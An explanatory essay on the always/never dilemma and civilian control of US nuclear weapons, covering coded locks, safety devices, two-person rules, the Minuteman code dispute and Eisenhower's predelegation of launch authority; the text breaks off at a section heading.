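# The always/never dilemma and the principal-agent theory of civilian control over nuclear weapons

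## What the always/never dilemma is

The always/never dilemma is a conflict between two demands in the control of nuclear weapons. Political leaders want the weapons always to work when they properly order their use, and never to be used by accident or without authority. Many measures that help meet one demand make the other harder to meet. Peter Feaver, a political scientist at Duke University who has studied relations between American civilians and their military for more than thirty years, named the dilemma.

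Suppose a submarine carrying nuclear missiles loses all contact with its capital, either because a transmitter has broken down or because an enemy has destroyed the government. If the crew needs a code from home to fire, an enemy can disarm the submarine by destroying the capital, but if it needs no code, it could also fire when only a transmitter has failed. Governments have resolved this differently for different weapons. Narang (2019), in *A New Framework for Thinking About Regional NC3?* (nuclear command, control and communications), reports that American submarine crews during the Cold War could fire even after losing contact with national leaders, and that British crews still can, because everything they need is on board. American bombers, by contrast, needed an order to attack. Carter (1985), in *The Command and Control of Nuclear War*, writes that they would take off on warning of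 an attack, fly north, circle at an assigned place and return home unless ordered to proceed.

### Why leaders want both

In *On the Authority to Order the Use of Nuclear Weapons*, a statement to the US Senate, Feaver (2017) derives "always" from deterrence. If an adversary believes a massive or clever first strike would leave the American arsenal unusable, it has a powerful reason to strike first, and early in a crisis. The weapons therefore have to stay usable after the worst attack anyone can plan. "Never" comes from the danger that a single detonation might set off an exchange that neither side could stop and that could threaten civilisation.

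The United States spends heavily on both goals. It builds communications to survive an attack and trains every level of command to offer the president workable options under any conditions. It also fits warheads with sensors that block detonation unless the warhead has gone through the spin, fall and change of altitude of a real delivery. Some of these measures hardly conflict. For example, sensors that stop a warhead from exploding when a crane drops it make it little less useful as a weapon, provided the sensors work. The conflict is sharpest over who is able to fire. In Feaver's example, giving lower commanders that ability would thwart an enemy who planned to win by striking the top of the chain of command, but would also increase the chance that somebody fires without permission or in confusion. Taking the ability away from those commanders would have the opposite effects.

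Tighter control does not reliably make weapons safer. Feaver describes a "paradox of control" in which subordinates work around restrictions that threaten to leave them unable to do their jobs, and their superiors may not know about these workarounds or fully understand them. Feaver concludes that no single balance is best. The right balance depends on technology and on the threats a country faces, so somebody has to keep adjusting it.

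### From the president to the crew

According to the Congressional Research Service, only the US president can authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and neither Congress nor the military can overrule the order. If sensors detect an attack, the president joins an emergency call with the defense secretary and the country's most senior officers, who describe the attack and the possible responses. The president chooses a prepared plan, or asks for another if there is time, and then proves their identity to officers at the Pentagon with codes from a card the president carries. The order goes to the Pentagon and to Strategic Command, which runs the country's long-range nuclear forces.

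Crews receive the launch order as an emergency action message, which Carter describes as short, encrypted and in a fixed format. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* (Hayes, 2026) describes the remaining steps, using a Strategic Command instruction that the US government released. The crew decodes the message, checks that it is valid and authentic, opens the coded lock if the weapon has one, and releases the weapon. There is little time for these steps because missiles from Russia would arrive in around 30 minutes, and missiles from submarines near the coast in perhaps half that. Some analysts cited by the Congressional Research Service think the president would have less than ten minutes to decide.

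*Pressing the Button* (Lewis and Tertrais, 2019) distinguishes the authority to use nuclear weapons, which is legal and political, from the physical ability to use them. In most nuclear states, people well below the head of government have that ability. An authentication code establishes authority by proving that the sender has the right to give the order, while an enabling code provides ability by unlocking the missile or the warhead. A crew that waits only for an authentication code is therefore able to fire before the order arrives, whereas a crew that needs an enabling code cannot fire until it receives one.

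### Control, and what happens without contact

Negative control refers to measures that prevent accidental or unauthorised use. Positive control means ensuring that a proper order reaches the crews and they carry it out. Carter summarises them as "Do not shoot until told" and "But respond reliably to authentic orders".

In peacetime, negative control takes priority. *Managerial Demands of Modern Weapons Systems* (Steinbruner, 1986) explains that a military that kept its peacetime procedures unaltered in a severe crisis would expose itself to decisive defeat, because an enemy would only have to destroy its central command. Forces on alert therefore shift towards positive control. Planners work out part of that shift beforehand, but the procedures are too complicated, too widely dispersed and too dependent on each commander's situation for anyone at the centre to direct all of it. So the balance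 leaders carefully chose in peacetime may not be the one they have in a crisis.

A decapitation attack kills or cuts off the leaders who can order nuclear use. Steinbruner, then at the Brookings Institution, estimated that the United States or the Soviet Union could disable the other's command system with between 1 and 5 percent of its arsenal, and thought 1 percent was probably enough. Such an attack would destroy the organisation that directs the weapons but leave large numbers of the weapons themselves intact.

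A government that fears decapitation can still reserve the ability to fire for its political leaders, which is called assertive control, or give it to commanders in the field, which is called delegative control. If a force loses contact with its leaders, it cannot fire under assertive control (it "fails safe") but still can under delegative control (it "fails deadly"). Narang considers these labels useful but too rigid, since a state may keep tight control of its weapons in peacetime and give commanders the ability to fire as war approaches. A force's rules and hardware may also imply different kinds of control. The bomber crews, for example, had instructions to turn back, but for much of the early Cold War they were physically able to drop their bombs.

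Feaver warns of designs that "fail impotent", leaving a country unable to answer an attack. An adversary who suspects that a force would fail this way has the incentive to strike first that deterrence was supposed to remove.

### How the idea took shape

Until the early 1980s officials seldom discussed these matters in public, and debate about nuclear war centred on the weapons themselves. That changed as analysts took up the danger of decapitation. The Nautilus Institute's *What Do We Want from the Nuclear Command and Control System?* credits Paul Bracken's *The Command and Control of Nuclear Forces* (1983) with a believable account of the basic issues despite the secrecy around them. In *Strategic Command and Control* (1985), Blair traced three decades of attempts to protect the American command system through procedures and backup channels, and found it still vulnerable to better Soviet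 weapons and to the physical effects of mass nuclear explosions. Carter and Steinbruner, with Charles Zraket, then edited *Managing Nuclear Operations* (1987), a collection on how the forces actually worked. In his chapter, Carter wrote that one could suggest remedies for particular weaknesses, but that none looked complete and the overall picture stayed "fuzzy".

Much of this work examined whether command would survive. In *Guarding the Guardians*, Feaver (1992) instead asked who held command, and traced how it was divided between American civilians and the military from the 1940s onwards. Scott Sagan took up the phrase "always/never" the next year in *The Limits of Safety*, a study of accidents and near-accidents in the American nuclear forces. In a passage reproduced in Milan's *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*, Sagan writes that leaders had asked the military commands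 "to do the impossible". The commands had to be ready to destroy an enormous variety of Soviet targets at a moment's notice, on any day of the year, even after a catastrophic attack on the United States, without ever having a serious accident or an unauthorised use.

Sagan judges that the commands did worse than the public knew but better than anyone could reasonably have expected, and he does not blame the failures on incompetence. Feaver describes a trade-off in which a government gets more of "always" or "never" by giving up some of the other. Sagan makes the stronger claim that no government can fully achieve "never", however much of "always" it gives up, because organisations have inherent limits to how safe they can be.

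### The third demand: civilian control

In their 2017 chapter, *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit*, Feaver and Geers turn the dilemma into a trilemma, citing Feaver's 1992 book. They add the demand that civilians control nuclear weapons far more closely than conventional ones. Measures that serve this demand can make the other two harder to reconcile. For example, if civilians in Washington hold every code, one attack on Washington can make the whole arsenal unusable. Communications that could survive any attack would greatly ease the problem, but Feaver and Geers judge that hardening them against every conceivable attack would be prohibitively expensive, even if engineers knew how to do it.

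Civilian control is a separate requirement from "never", as an episode from the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 shows. According to Steinbruner, the US Navy ran very extensive operations against submarines under its own rules of engagement, without the advance knowledge of the executive committee through which President Kennedy was managing the crisis. The Navy used no nuclear weapon, so "never" held. But it was hunting submarines while the committee was trying to closely control American actions elsewhere. Steinbruner concedes that nobody knows what the committee would have decided had it considered the matter, and that such episodes may have helped to resolve the crisis. Even if they did help, civilians had not made the choice. *Principals with Agency* (2022) similarly argues that civilian control means little unless civilians routinely make the choices themselves.

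Predelegation, in which a president authorises commanders in advance to fire under stated conditions, can also meet one demand without the other. A commander who fired under those conditions would have the authority to do so, but a soldier would have decided when to fire.

It matters who decides because civilians and military officers may want different things. Feaver and Geers suggest that officers under attack may want to use nuclear weapons to protect their forces, or may feel that they must "use them or lose them", while civilians may prefer to accept the losses to keep the war from escalating. Social scientists call this a principal-agent relationship, in which a principal delegates a task to an agent whose interests and knowledge may differ from the principal's. Here elected civilians are the principal and the military is the agent, and Feaver later built a general theory of civilian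 control on this relationship. The difference in knowledge matters even when a president has sole legal authority over nuclear weapons, which seems to be the strongest form of civilian control. CSIS's *Nuclear Command and Civilian Control* calls that control precarious because presidents may defer to military expertise.

### Two error rates

No real system fully achieves "always" or "never", so each can be restated as an error rate. The first is the probability that weapons are not used when properly ordered, P(no use | proper order). The second is the probability that they are used without a proper order, P(use | no proper order). Leaders would like both to be zero. The Department of Defense similarly distinguishes a weapon's reliability, which is the probability that it performs as designed, from its safety, which means preventing a nuclear detonation in all circumstances except when the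 president directs one. Decapitation does not fit this scheme perfectly, because leaders who have been killed cannot give orders. A government that fears decapitation will want to count it as a failure if its forces do not carry out retaliation that its leaders would have ordered had they lived.

No country has fought a nuclear war against a nuclear-armed enemy, so nobody can measure how often a wartime order to use nuclear weapons would fail to be carried out. The US military uses indirect measures instead. Hayes reports that Strategic Command requires estimates of the probability that crews will receive a valid message and do everything needed to commit a weapon. Where possible, flight tests begin with an exercise message. Twice a year, missile crews rehearse a launch and stop just short of firing. Radio links between airborne command posts and missile silos get the top grade at 99 percent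 connectivity and fail below 96 percent.

The official figure for weapon reliability, however, leaves out the crews' performance and anything the enemy might do. In Hayes's invented example, a missile works 90 percent of the time and its crew receives and acts on a valid order 85 percent of the time, so the chance of success is 0.90 × 0.85 = 0.765. This calculation assumes that the two kinds of failure are independent, which could easily be wrong if an attack caused both at once.

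More peacetime testing would not close this gap. General John Hyten, then head of Strategic Command, told Congress in 2019 that he had not once lost contact with the nuclear force in his 27 months in the post, but nobody was trying to disrupt that contact. Carter argued in a 1987 chapter, as Hayes summarises it, that contact in wartime would vary with time: explosions would disturb radio signals, aircraft would fly out of range, and batteries and generators would run down. A single probability of contact would be too uncertain to mean much. People would also improvise, and the military cannot fully rehearse improvisation without weakening the procedures that guard against unauthorised use.

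No unauthorised nuclear detonation is known to have occurred since 1945. This is reassuring but doesn't rule out a substantial risk. If the yearly risk had been constant, zero events in about 80 years would be compatible, at the 95 percent confidence level, with a rate of almost 4 percent a year. The risk has surely varied, since forces loosen negative control in a crisis and most of those years were calm.

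Near misses are ambiguous evidence about nuclear safety, because an alarm that ends without a launch can be taken to show either that the safeguards work or how close they came to failing. Sagan calls this the "catch 22 of close calls", a phrase that a Hudson Institute study takes up. In the summer of 1980, a faulty component at the North American air defence headquarters began to generate false warnings of a Soviet missile attack. Carter considered the incident unimportant because the signals did not resemble a plausible attack and international tension was low, but he thought a subtler fault at a tenser time could be more troublesome.

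If such a fault had persuaded the president to retaliate, the crews would have fired on a proper order, and neither error rate would have counted the launch as an error. Dumbacher, in *Who Can Start Nuclear War*, observes that past reforms were meant to stop rogue commanders and mistakes by crews, whereas today's proposals are meant to prevent an unwise first strike by a president who has the authority to order it.

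## Locks, codes and two-person rules

A nuclear weapon can go off without an order because of an accident, because a thief or an enemy has obtained it, or because the people entrusted with it decide to use it. Sandia National Laboratories, which engineers the non-nuclear parts of American warheads, treats these as separate problems. In *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories*, Stevens (2001) calls the three disciplines safety, security and use control. In a 2005 study of American weapon safety, Elliott traces several safety features to severe accidents in the 1960s, but most control devices to political worries, such as the deployment of weapons to countries that might prove unstable.

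### Permissive action links

A permissive action link (PAL) is a coded lock that prevents a crew from arming or launching a weapon until someone enters the right code. In a simple electrical version, an open switch inside the weapon interrupts a circuit needed for arming. A higher headquarters keeps the code and sends it to the crew with the order to fire, or earlier if war looks close. The crew enters it on a portable device or, for a bomb on an aircraft, through a cable. The right code closes the switch and lets the crew begin arming the weapon, which still needs all its other signals to detonate.

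The first such locks were mechanical, with three-number combinations. Some later ones had five numbers, so that two people could each hold part of the combination. Electrical locks followed, with codes of four, then six, then twelve digits. A four-digit code has only 10,000 possibilities, so someone left alone with the weapon could try them all. Later PALs therefore allow only a few attempts. Three guesses at a six-digit code would succeed about three times in a million. Designers also bury the lock deep inside the weapon, so that nobody can bypass it without taking the weapon apart.

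A PAL lowers the chance that a weapon will be used without an order, but it makes a proper order more likely to fail, because the code may not arrive or the lock may malfunction. Attempts are also limited, so a crew that mistypes the code under fire can run out of tries. The newest type of PAL then disables the weapon, which probably has to go back to the factory.

The locks have also helped indirectly with "always". In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered PALs for American nuclear weapons in Europe, where host countries had partial control of some of them. The services had resisted the locks, but with them the United States could spread its weapons over more sites without losing control of them, which would make it harder for an enemy to destroy or capture them all quickly. The locks came into use slowly, and in 1981 about half of American nuclear weapons still had only mechanical ones.

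### Accidents, strong links and weak links

A code does little to stop an accident, since a crash or fire can send current through a weapon's wiring without anyone entering the code. To guard against this with early American bombs, crews kept the nuclear material apart from the explosives until they needed the bomb. In the late 1950s the United States introduced "sealed-pit" weapons, which contain the nuclear material from the start. These were ready to use immediately, which helped meet the "always" requirement, but their nuclear material was no longer visibly separate from the explosives.

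The National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014) reports that in 1958 the Joint Chiefs of Staff called the risk of an accidental detonation a "negligible factor", partly because a detonation needed four separate control mechanisms to operate. A Sandia study of February 1959 was less reassuring. Its main author, the physicist Carl Carlson, thought safety was a matter of "playing percentages" as long as the military wanted weapons at high readiness. That same month General Thomas Power, the head of Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, wrote of finding "a point of balance" between safety and quick, reliable use.

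In January 1961 a B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and two Mark 39 hydrogen bombs fell from it. The Pentagon was keeping armed bombers in the air around the clock so that a surprise attack could not destroy them all on the ground (Arms Control Wonk, 2013). It ended the practice in 1968, after further crashes in Spain and Greenland.

Both bombs had their arming switches at "safe". As the aircraft broke up, lanyards pulled out the first bomb's safety pins, its generator began to supply power, and it started its arming sequence as though a crew had dropped it. It landed almost intact and did not detonate because its arming switch was still at "safe". The second bomb fell without a working parachute, so its timer never started the high-voltage battery. The impact turned its switch to "armed" but also damaged the switch's contacts.

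Parker Jones, then the head of Sandia's nuclear weapons safety department, reviewed the accident in 1969. He found that three of the first bomb's four safety devices had failed. In a memo quoted by KVPR (2013), he credited the country's escape to the fourth, a "simple, dynamo-technology, low voltage switch". That switch worked as its designers intended, but the second bomb shows how little protection it gave, because an impact alone could turn the same kind of switch to "armed". The National Security Archive notes that this type of switch had failed in other incidents. Nobody can reliably quantify how close the first bomb came to detonating.

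Sandia's later answer, which it developed in 1972, was to surround the firing electronics with a barrier that keeps out stray electricity, and to control the few ways through it. It works as follows:

1. A strong link, usually a motor-driven switch, keeps the firing circuit disconnected. It is tough enough to stay open through a severe accident.
2. The strong link closes only when it receives a particular sequence of signals. A typical sequence has 24 steps, each taking one of two values, so there are 2^24, or about 17 million, possible patterns. Designers avoid regular patterns, which a damaged circuit might produce by chance.
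3. A weapon can have two strong links in series. One responds to a signal that a person intends to use the weapon, and the other to motion that matches a real flight.
4. A weak link is a part that the weapon needs in order to detonate and that fails early in an accident. An example is a capacitor that stops working at a temperature the strong link can still withstand. Engineers place the two close together, so that a fire reaches both and destroys the weak link first.

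Strong links lower the chance of an accidental detonation. They also raise the chance of a dud somewhat, because they add parts that can break and some lock permanently after one wrong signal. The signal patterns are not secret and the crew's own equipment generates them, so a strong link, unlike a PAL, does not make the crew depend on a message from the capital.

The new links entered service from 1977, after Sandia engineers led by Bob Peurifoy had begun a campaign to retrofit or retire older designs, but more than a decade later only 52 percent of the stockpile had them. The National Security Archive describes a standard from the late 1960s that limited the yearly risk of an accidental detonation, across an arsenal of ten thousand weapons or more, to one in a million. In the mid-1970s reviewers found that they could not calculate the risk for some accidents. Senior officials accepted gradual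 improvement because no accidental detonation had happened, but that record is weak evidence that the risk was as low as one in a million.

### The warheads that would not arm

The W47 warhead shows how a safety device can put a weapon's reliability at risk. American submarines carried it on Polaris missiles from 1960 to 1974. Its designers at the Livermore laboratory wanted it to be "one-point safe", meaning that if its explosives went off at a single point, as they might in an accident, there would be no significant nuclear yield. They had not achieved this when the United States stopped nuclear testing in 1958, and without tests they could not develop a design that was safe in itself, so they added a mechanical safing device that had to move out of the way when the warhead armed.

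Chemical corrosion then damaged the mechanism. It would not complete its movement in many of the warheads that inspectors sampled, which meant that a large and growing share of the W47s would be duds as they aged. Submarines were supposed to be the part of the arsenal that could still retaliate after a first strike. The mechanism was meant to prevent unwanted detonation ("never"), but its corrosion made the warheads much less likely to detonate when ordered ("always"). In peacetime, only inspection could have revealed the problem.

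Livermore solved the problem by replacing the warhead's first stage with one that was one-point safe without any moving part, and confirmed the new design with a nuclear test. The change made the warhead more reliable and kept its protection against accidents. The lanyards at Goldsboro were a similar case. General Power had wanted to get rid of them because they were awkward to use, and the accident showed that they were also dangerous.

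### Two people and two crews

The two-person rule forbids anyone to be alone with a nuclear weapon or its controls. A Minuteman launch control centre is an underground post from which a crew controls land-based missiles. According to the National Park Service's *EWO Countdown*, two officers there hear the coded order over a speaker, check that it is authentic and open a red safe that holds two launch keys. The key switches are too far apart for one person to turn both.

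*The myth of the big red button*, an Air Force article by Wiese, describes the present launch procedure. The crew first enables the missile with a code, which one officer compares to cocking a pistol. The two officers then turn their keys and switches at the same time, which sends a single "launch vote" to the missile. A launch takes votes from two separate crews, so one crew cannot launch alone. If one crew tries to block an authorised launch, several others can override it. An aircraft can also launch the missiles by radio if the crews below are out of action.

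Requiring two officers lowers the chance of unauthorised use but raises the chance that an authorised launch fails, because either officer may refuse, panic or fall ill. The votes of other crews partly offset this risk of failure.

The Personnel Reliability Program is the Defense Department's screening of everyone who works with nuclear weapons. It covers their health, state of mind, and conduct at work and at home for as long as they hold the job. Wiese presents it as a safeguard against both errors, since it removes people who might launch without an order and people who might not turn their keys when ordered. It probably does help with both, but it may also make crews more alike, and a crew selected for turning keys on every valid order will do so even when that order is mistaken.

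Screening does not ensure that people follow the rules. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *ICBM Crew Punished* reports that three members of a Minuteman crew at Minot, North Dakota, fell asleep while they had classified launch code devices with them. The Air Force removed all three from missile duty and disciplined six more officers. Blair (2015), a former launch officer, cites a list of nearly 1,500 reportable incidents involving Air Force nuclear weapons between 2009 and 2013. The incidents range from mechanical faults to breaches of safety rules, and most did not necessarily bring anyone near a launch, but some of the breaches were intentional.

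### How design changes both errors

A simple calculation shows what these arrangements can achieve. Suppose that each key-holder has a 1 percent chance of acting without orders and a 1 percent chance of failing to act when ordered, and that different people's errors are independent. These numbers are invented and much too high for real crews.

Suppose each of two key-holders has a 1 percent chance of launching without authority and a 1 percent chance of failing to carry out a proper order, independently of the other. If a launch needs both key-holders, the probability of unauthorised use is 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or 0.01 percent, but the probability that a proper order fails is 1 − 0.99² = 0.0199, or 1.99 percent. If either key-holder can launch alone, the probability of unauthorised use is 1.99 percent and the probability that a proper order fails is 0.01 percent.

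Now suppose there are three key-holders and any two can launch. Unauthorised use requires at least two of them to act without orders:

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ = 0.000298, or about 0.03 percent.

A proper order fails only if at least two of the three fail to act, so the probability of failure is the same.

| Who must act | Use without an order | Failure when ordered |
|---|---|---|
| One key-holder | 1% | 1% |
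| Both of two | 0.01% | 1.99% |
| Either of two | 1.99% | 0.01% |
| Any two of three | 0.03% | 0.03% |
| Any three of five | 0.001% | 0.001% |

With a fixed number of key-holders, the only choice is how many must agree, and requiring more of them always makes unauthorized launch less likely and failure to carry out a valid order more likely. Adding key-holders can reduce both errors. Requiring two of three to agree makes both less likely than relying on one, and requiring three of five makes both less likely than requiring two of two. The Minuteman voting system applies this principle by requiring votes from two crews out of a larger group.

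Feaver's trade-off therefore holds for a given design and budget. A government can get more of both "always" and "never" with a better design, as it did when Livermore rebuilt the W47.

### When failures share a cause

Everything in the table depends on the errors being independent. The Joint Chiefs' confidence in 1958 rested on a similar assumption. If four safety devices each failed independently in one crash out of ten, all four would fail together in one crash out of 10,000. But a crash shakes, tears and burns all the devices at once, and the Goldsboro crash defeated three on the same bomb. Corrosion in the W47 was also a shared cause of failure. Carrying many missiles on a submarine adds little reliability if the same part is decaying in all of them.

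For codes, the most important shared cause is an attack on communications. Take the three key-holders again, and suppose they also need a code from the capital, and that an attack has a 10 percent chance of cutting every link that could carry it. The probability that a proper order fails is now

0.10 + 0.90 × 0.000298 = 0.1003, or about 10 percent.

More key-holders would not help, because they would all be waiting for the same code. Giving the crews the code in advance would bring the failure rate back down to 0.03 percent, but if the lock was perfect, it would also raise the rate of unauthorised use from zero to 0.03 percent. Sending the code by several routes avoids this return to the original dilemma only if no single attack can cut them all, and Feaver and Geers, as noted earlier, doubt that any country could afford to guarantee that.

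Shared causes can also produce unauthorised use. A forged message or a convincing false report of war would reach all three key-holders, and if they all believed it, their mistakes would not be independent. Even a 0.1 percent chance of this would more than quadruple the rate of unauthorised use under the two-of-three rule, to 0.13 percent.

Maintenance teams used to install new Minuteman codes at each silo, but crews now send them from the launch control centres, according to MilitarySpot's *ICBM Launch Codes Changed Remotely*. This should help security because fewer people have to visit the missiles with code equipment, though a mistake in the new process could presumably affect more missiles at once.

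### Were the Minuteman codes all zeros?

A coded lock restrains a crew only if the crew does not already have the code. In a 2004 essay, Blair alleged that Strategic Air Command had kept the Minuteman code set to eight zeros from 1962 to 1977 because it worried more about launch delays than about unauthorised launches. After press reports revived the story in 2013, the House Armed Services Committee asked the Air Force about it. The Air Force replied that a code of eight zeros had "never been used to enable" a Minuteman, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014), which took the text of the reply from *Foreign Policy*. Blair quotes the denial in a slightly wider form, "to enable or launch".

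Blair answered with extracts from official documents. The Minuteman manual, as revised in June 1973, gives 00000000 as the normal setting of the code switches. The launch checklist in the same manual had no step for entering another code, and the crew only turned a switch to "enable". This suggests that the zeros were the working code and not just where the switches rested between uses. Blair added that thousands of former crew members could confirm that the zeros stayed in place during the firing procedure. By March 1978 the checklist had a new step for inserting an unlock code.

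An extract from Strategic Air Command's own history for 1977 is the best evidence that launch crews had once had a working code with them, because it does not depend on what the digits were. The command wanted to let one crew member sleep on duty. To do this safely, it had to end the launch centre's "independent launch capability" by removing the enabling code from the centre and installing a panel that needed a code sent with the launch order. Nuclear Companion's *Rapid Execution and Combat Targeting* also describes this programme, called Rivet Save, which cut the number of crew members by a third.

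The documents reached the public through Blair, who is a party to the dispute, and the extracts are short. But the extracts are specific, consistent with one another, and cited by page number. By Blair's account, the Air Force also told Congress that crews in the 1970s already had to receive a code before a launch. The command's own history contradicts this for the years before the 1977 change. Blair is therefore very probably right that crews could once enable the missiles without outside help, and the code was probably eight zeros. The suggestion that the Air Force went against the spirit of Kennedy's 1962 order is weaker, because the order covered weapons in Europe and the Minutemen were in the United States.

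If this account is correct, the Minuteman force relied for about fifteen years on its two-person rule and on the need for a second crew. Blair says crews were already breaking the two-person rule by sleeping on duty. The command then introduced a real coded lock so that it could relax the rule and save money on crews. This made unauthorised launch harder, but it also meant that an authorised launch depended on crews receiving a code.

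Secrecy is one reason such a basic fact is still disputed decades later. The European Leadership Network's *Guarding the unthinkable* (2025) recommends that nuclear-armed states regularly review their safeguards against accidental and unauthorised use, and be more open about them.

### Submarines

American ballistic missile submarines went without coded locks for much longer. Radio messages reach a submerged submarine slowly and with difficulty, so if the locks had needed a code from shore, an attack on the capital or the transmitters would have been especially likely to leave the fleet unable to fire. The dangers that had led Kennedy to order locks on weapons in Europe were also smaller at sea, where there was no host government and a thief could hardly reach the missiles.

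The Navy relied on people instead. The captain and the executive officer, the second in command, had to agree that an order was valid, and other crew members had to take part in the launch. This made it difficult for one person to fire, but did not restrain the crew as a whole.

The US Navy was the last service to adopt coded control, in 1996 or 1997. American submarines now keep the keys needed for a launch in safes, and nobody on board knows the combination to some of these safes until it arrives with the launch order. An American crew can therefore no longer start a nuclear war on its own, but it also cannot retaliate unless somebody ashore or in the air survives with both the combination and the authority to send it. British submarines still have no such lock.

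## Predelegation of launch authority in the United States

The authority to send a launch order comes from the president, whom an enemy might kill in the first minutes of a war. From the mid-1950s, presidents prepared for this possibility by predelegation, giving a few senior commanders that authority in advance.

*First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960* (Burr, 2001) reports that scholars first mentioned these arrangements in print in the early 1980s, but that the government released no documents about them until 1998. The National Security Archive, where Burr runs nuclear history research, obtained the documents. Later releases revealed much of the general outline of the arrangements, but censors have removed many of the most important passages.

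### Air defence, 1955 to 1957

Predelegation began with weapons for shooting down bombers. In February 1955 a panel under James Killian, the president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, advised President Eisenhower to make nuclear warheads the main armament of American air defence. Bombers were hard to hit, and a nuclear warhead could destroy one without a direct hit. The National Security Archive's *Deployments Had Dangerous Potential Because of Predelegation Arrangements* (2010) reproduces the panel's reasoning. The panel also asked for "advance authority for the instant use of atomic warheads", because the time between detecting a raid and having to fire would be too short to consult the president. It thought people on the ground would be in little danger, because all the air-defence warheads together would have about the explosive power of one strategic weapon.

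Before Eisenhower signed the authorization on 18 April 1956, any use of a nuclear weapon needed the president's explicit permission. *Memorandum From Lay to Gray*, a 1958 analysis by the executive secretary of the National Security Council, describes the authorization as covering defence against air attack over the United States, its territories and the air defence zones along its coasts.

This part of the policy soon became public. In September 1957 General Earle Partridge, who commanded the country's air defences, told *U.S. News and World Report* that the president had approved the use of any weapon against a hostile aircraft. Few people noticed until the *New York Times* repeated the story a year later. The Pentagon then found that it had cleared the interview, and tightened its rules on public comment.

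### Widening the authority, 1957 to 1959

On 22 May 1957 Eisenhower approved a much broader authorization. As Lay summarises it, the new provisions covered attacks on the United States by sea, attacks on American forces abroad or in international waters, and retaliation for a nuclear attack on the continental United States. They would allow commanders to strike an enemy's homeland as well as the bombers coming from it. The authorization was not to take effect until the Defense Department had written detailed instructions, the State Department had agreed to them and Eisenhower had approved them. This process took until 1959.

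The drafters spent much of their effort defining an attack. A draft from February 1957, which Wellerstein (2020) describes in *Authorization for the Expenditure of Nuclear Weapons (Draft)*, ruled out nuclear use against minor attacks or in defence of minor forces. By August 1958 the drafters had defined an attack as a "major hostile assault" that posed an immediate and vital threat to the United States or major American forces. Lay noticed that their examples stretched this definition. A single submarine trying to enter a major American port underwater counted as an attack. Commanders could also assume that an unidentified submarine or aircraft taking part in an attack was Soviet or Chinese, and Lay asked what would happen if it belonged to a Middle Eastern country.

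Eisenhower had similar doubts. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conference with the President* records a December 1958 meeting at which he asked whether a commander would destroy targets on land to protect the rest of the fleet if an enemy submarine fired two torpedoes at an aircraft carrier. He also cited the sinking of the American gunboat *Panay* by Japanese aircraft in China in 1937 as the kind of incident he did not want to grow into a major war. Officials confirmed that the instructions covered non-nuclear attacks that threatened to destroy American forces overseas. They assured him that this document set out only principles, and that he would approve each commander's separate instructions.

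At the same meeting, Eisenhower approved a plan to spread nuclear weapons across more bases. General Nathan Twining, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, conceded that this would reduce control, but warned that weapons stored elsewhere might not reach commanders in time. Predelegation would therefore give launch authority to commanders who were also getting more weapons.

Eisenhower approved the general instructions in early 1959 and kept revising them until May 1960. He had the Pentagon brief the commanders in person so that nobody would read the instructions as "giving license" to use nuclear weapons. Only six or seven commanders were to see the text, and each had to certify that he had shown it to no one else.

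### What the instructions allowed

The public still has no complete text of the instructions. The surviving parts of *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC*, which the Joint Chiefs of Staff gave the head of Strategic Air Command in late 1959, show how the authority worked. Other commanders' versions and a later White House summary fill some of the gaps.

The president gave the authority to "Authorizing Commanders", who headed large commands such as Strategic Air Command or the American forces in Europe and the Atlantic. The 1957 authorization allowed delegation only as far down as the commanders of numbered armies, fleets and air forces. According to the National Security Archive, Eisenhower did not want even an army commander in Europe to receive the authority without his specific approval. For retaliation, the secretary of defense could also give the order if the president and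 his successors could not be reached (National Security Archive, 2001).

**Conditions for use and permitted targets.** McGeorge Bundy, President Johnson's national security adviser, listed four situations in which a commander could use nuclear weapons in the White House's *Summary of the existing plans for emergency use of nuclear weapons* (1964). The summary covered an updated version of the plans, which Johnson understood to be basically the same as Eisenhower's.

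| Situation | Effort to reach the president | Permitted targets |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear attack on the US through air or space | None, if the delay would let the attack through | Military targets in the air |
| Imminent missile attack on the US from the sea | None, if the delay would let the attack through | Military targets at sea |
| Nuclear attack on the US that calls for retaliation | Every effort | The Soviet Union |
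| Major assault on major US forces at sea or abroad | Every effort consistent with preserving the command | The hostile forces, but not the Soviet Union itself |

The 1957 draft limited the number and size of weapons to what was necessary and allowed their use only against military targets. The 1959 instructions confined use to "circumstances of grave necessity". The released text sets no numerical limit, although the censored paragraphs on "operational limitations" may contain one. Commanders who fired from an ally's territory had to respect any agreement with its government. This was weaker than the 1957 wording, which required the host country's consent for one kind of defensive use.

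Predelegated authority lasted only until the commander could communicate with the president or someone empowered to act for him. The Atlantic commander also had to warn his bomber crews that he might recall them before they reached their targets. Nobody can recall a ballistic missile, so this safeguard lost much of its value as missiles replaced bombers.

The rule about contact has a weakness. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic* required the commander to prepare every possible means of communication in advance and try them all. If he established that communication was impossible, he could "assume that an attack has occurred on the United States". Eisenhower had insisted that a commander must know that a nuclear attack had taken place, but this rule let him infer one from a failure to make contact, unless the censored text around this passage adds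 further conditions.

Invented numbers show how much depends on trying every channel. Suppose that the chance of an attack on any given day is 1 in 100,000, that an attack would silence all of a commander's links to Washington 90 percent of the time, and that ordinary faults silence any one link on one day in 100. For a commander with a single link, the probability that silence means an attack is about

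0.000009 / (0.000009 + 0.01) = 0.0009, or 0.09 percent.

If the commander has three links and their ordinary faults are independent, all three fail innocently on only one day in a million. The probability is then

0.000009 / (0.000009 + 0.000001) = 0.9, or 90 percent.

That still leaves a one-in-ten chance of retaliating against a country that has not attacked. The risk would be greater if a single fault or solar storm could interrupt several links at once.

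### Kennedy and Johnson

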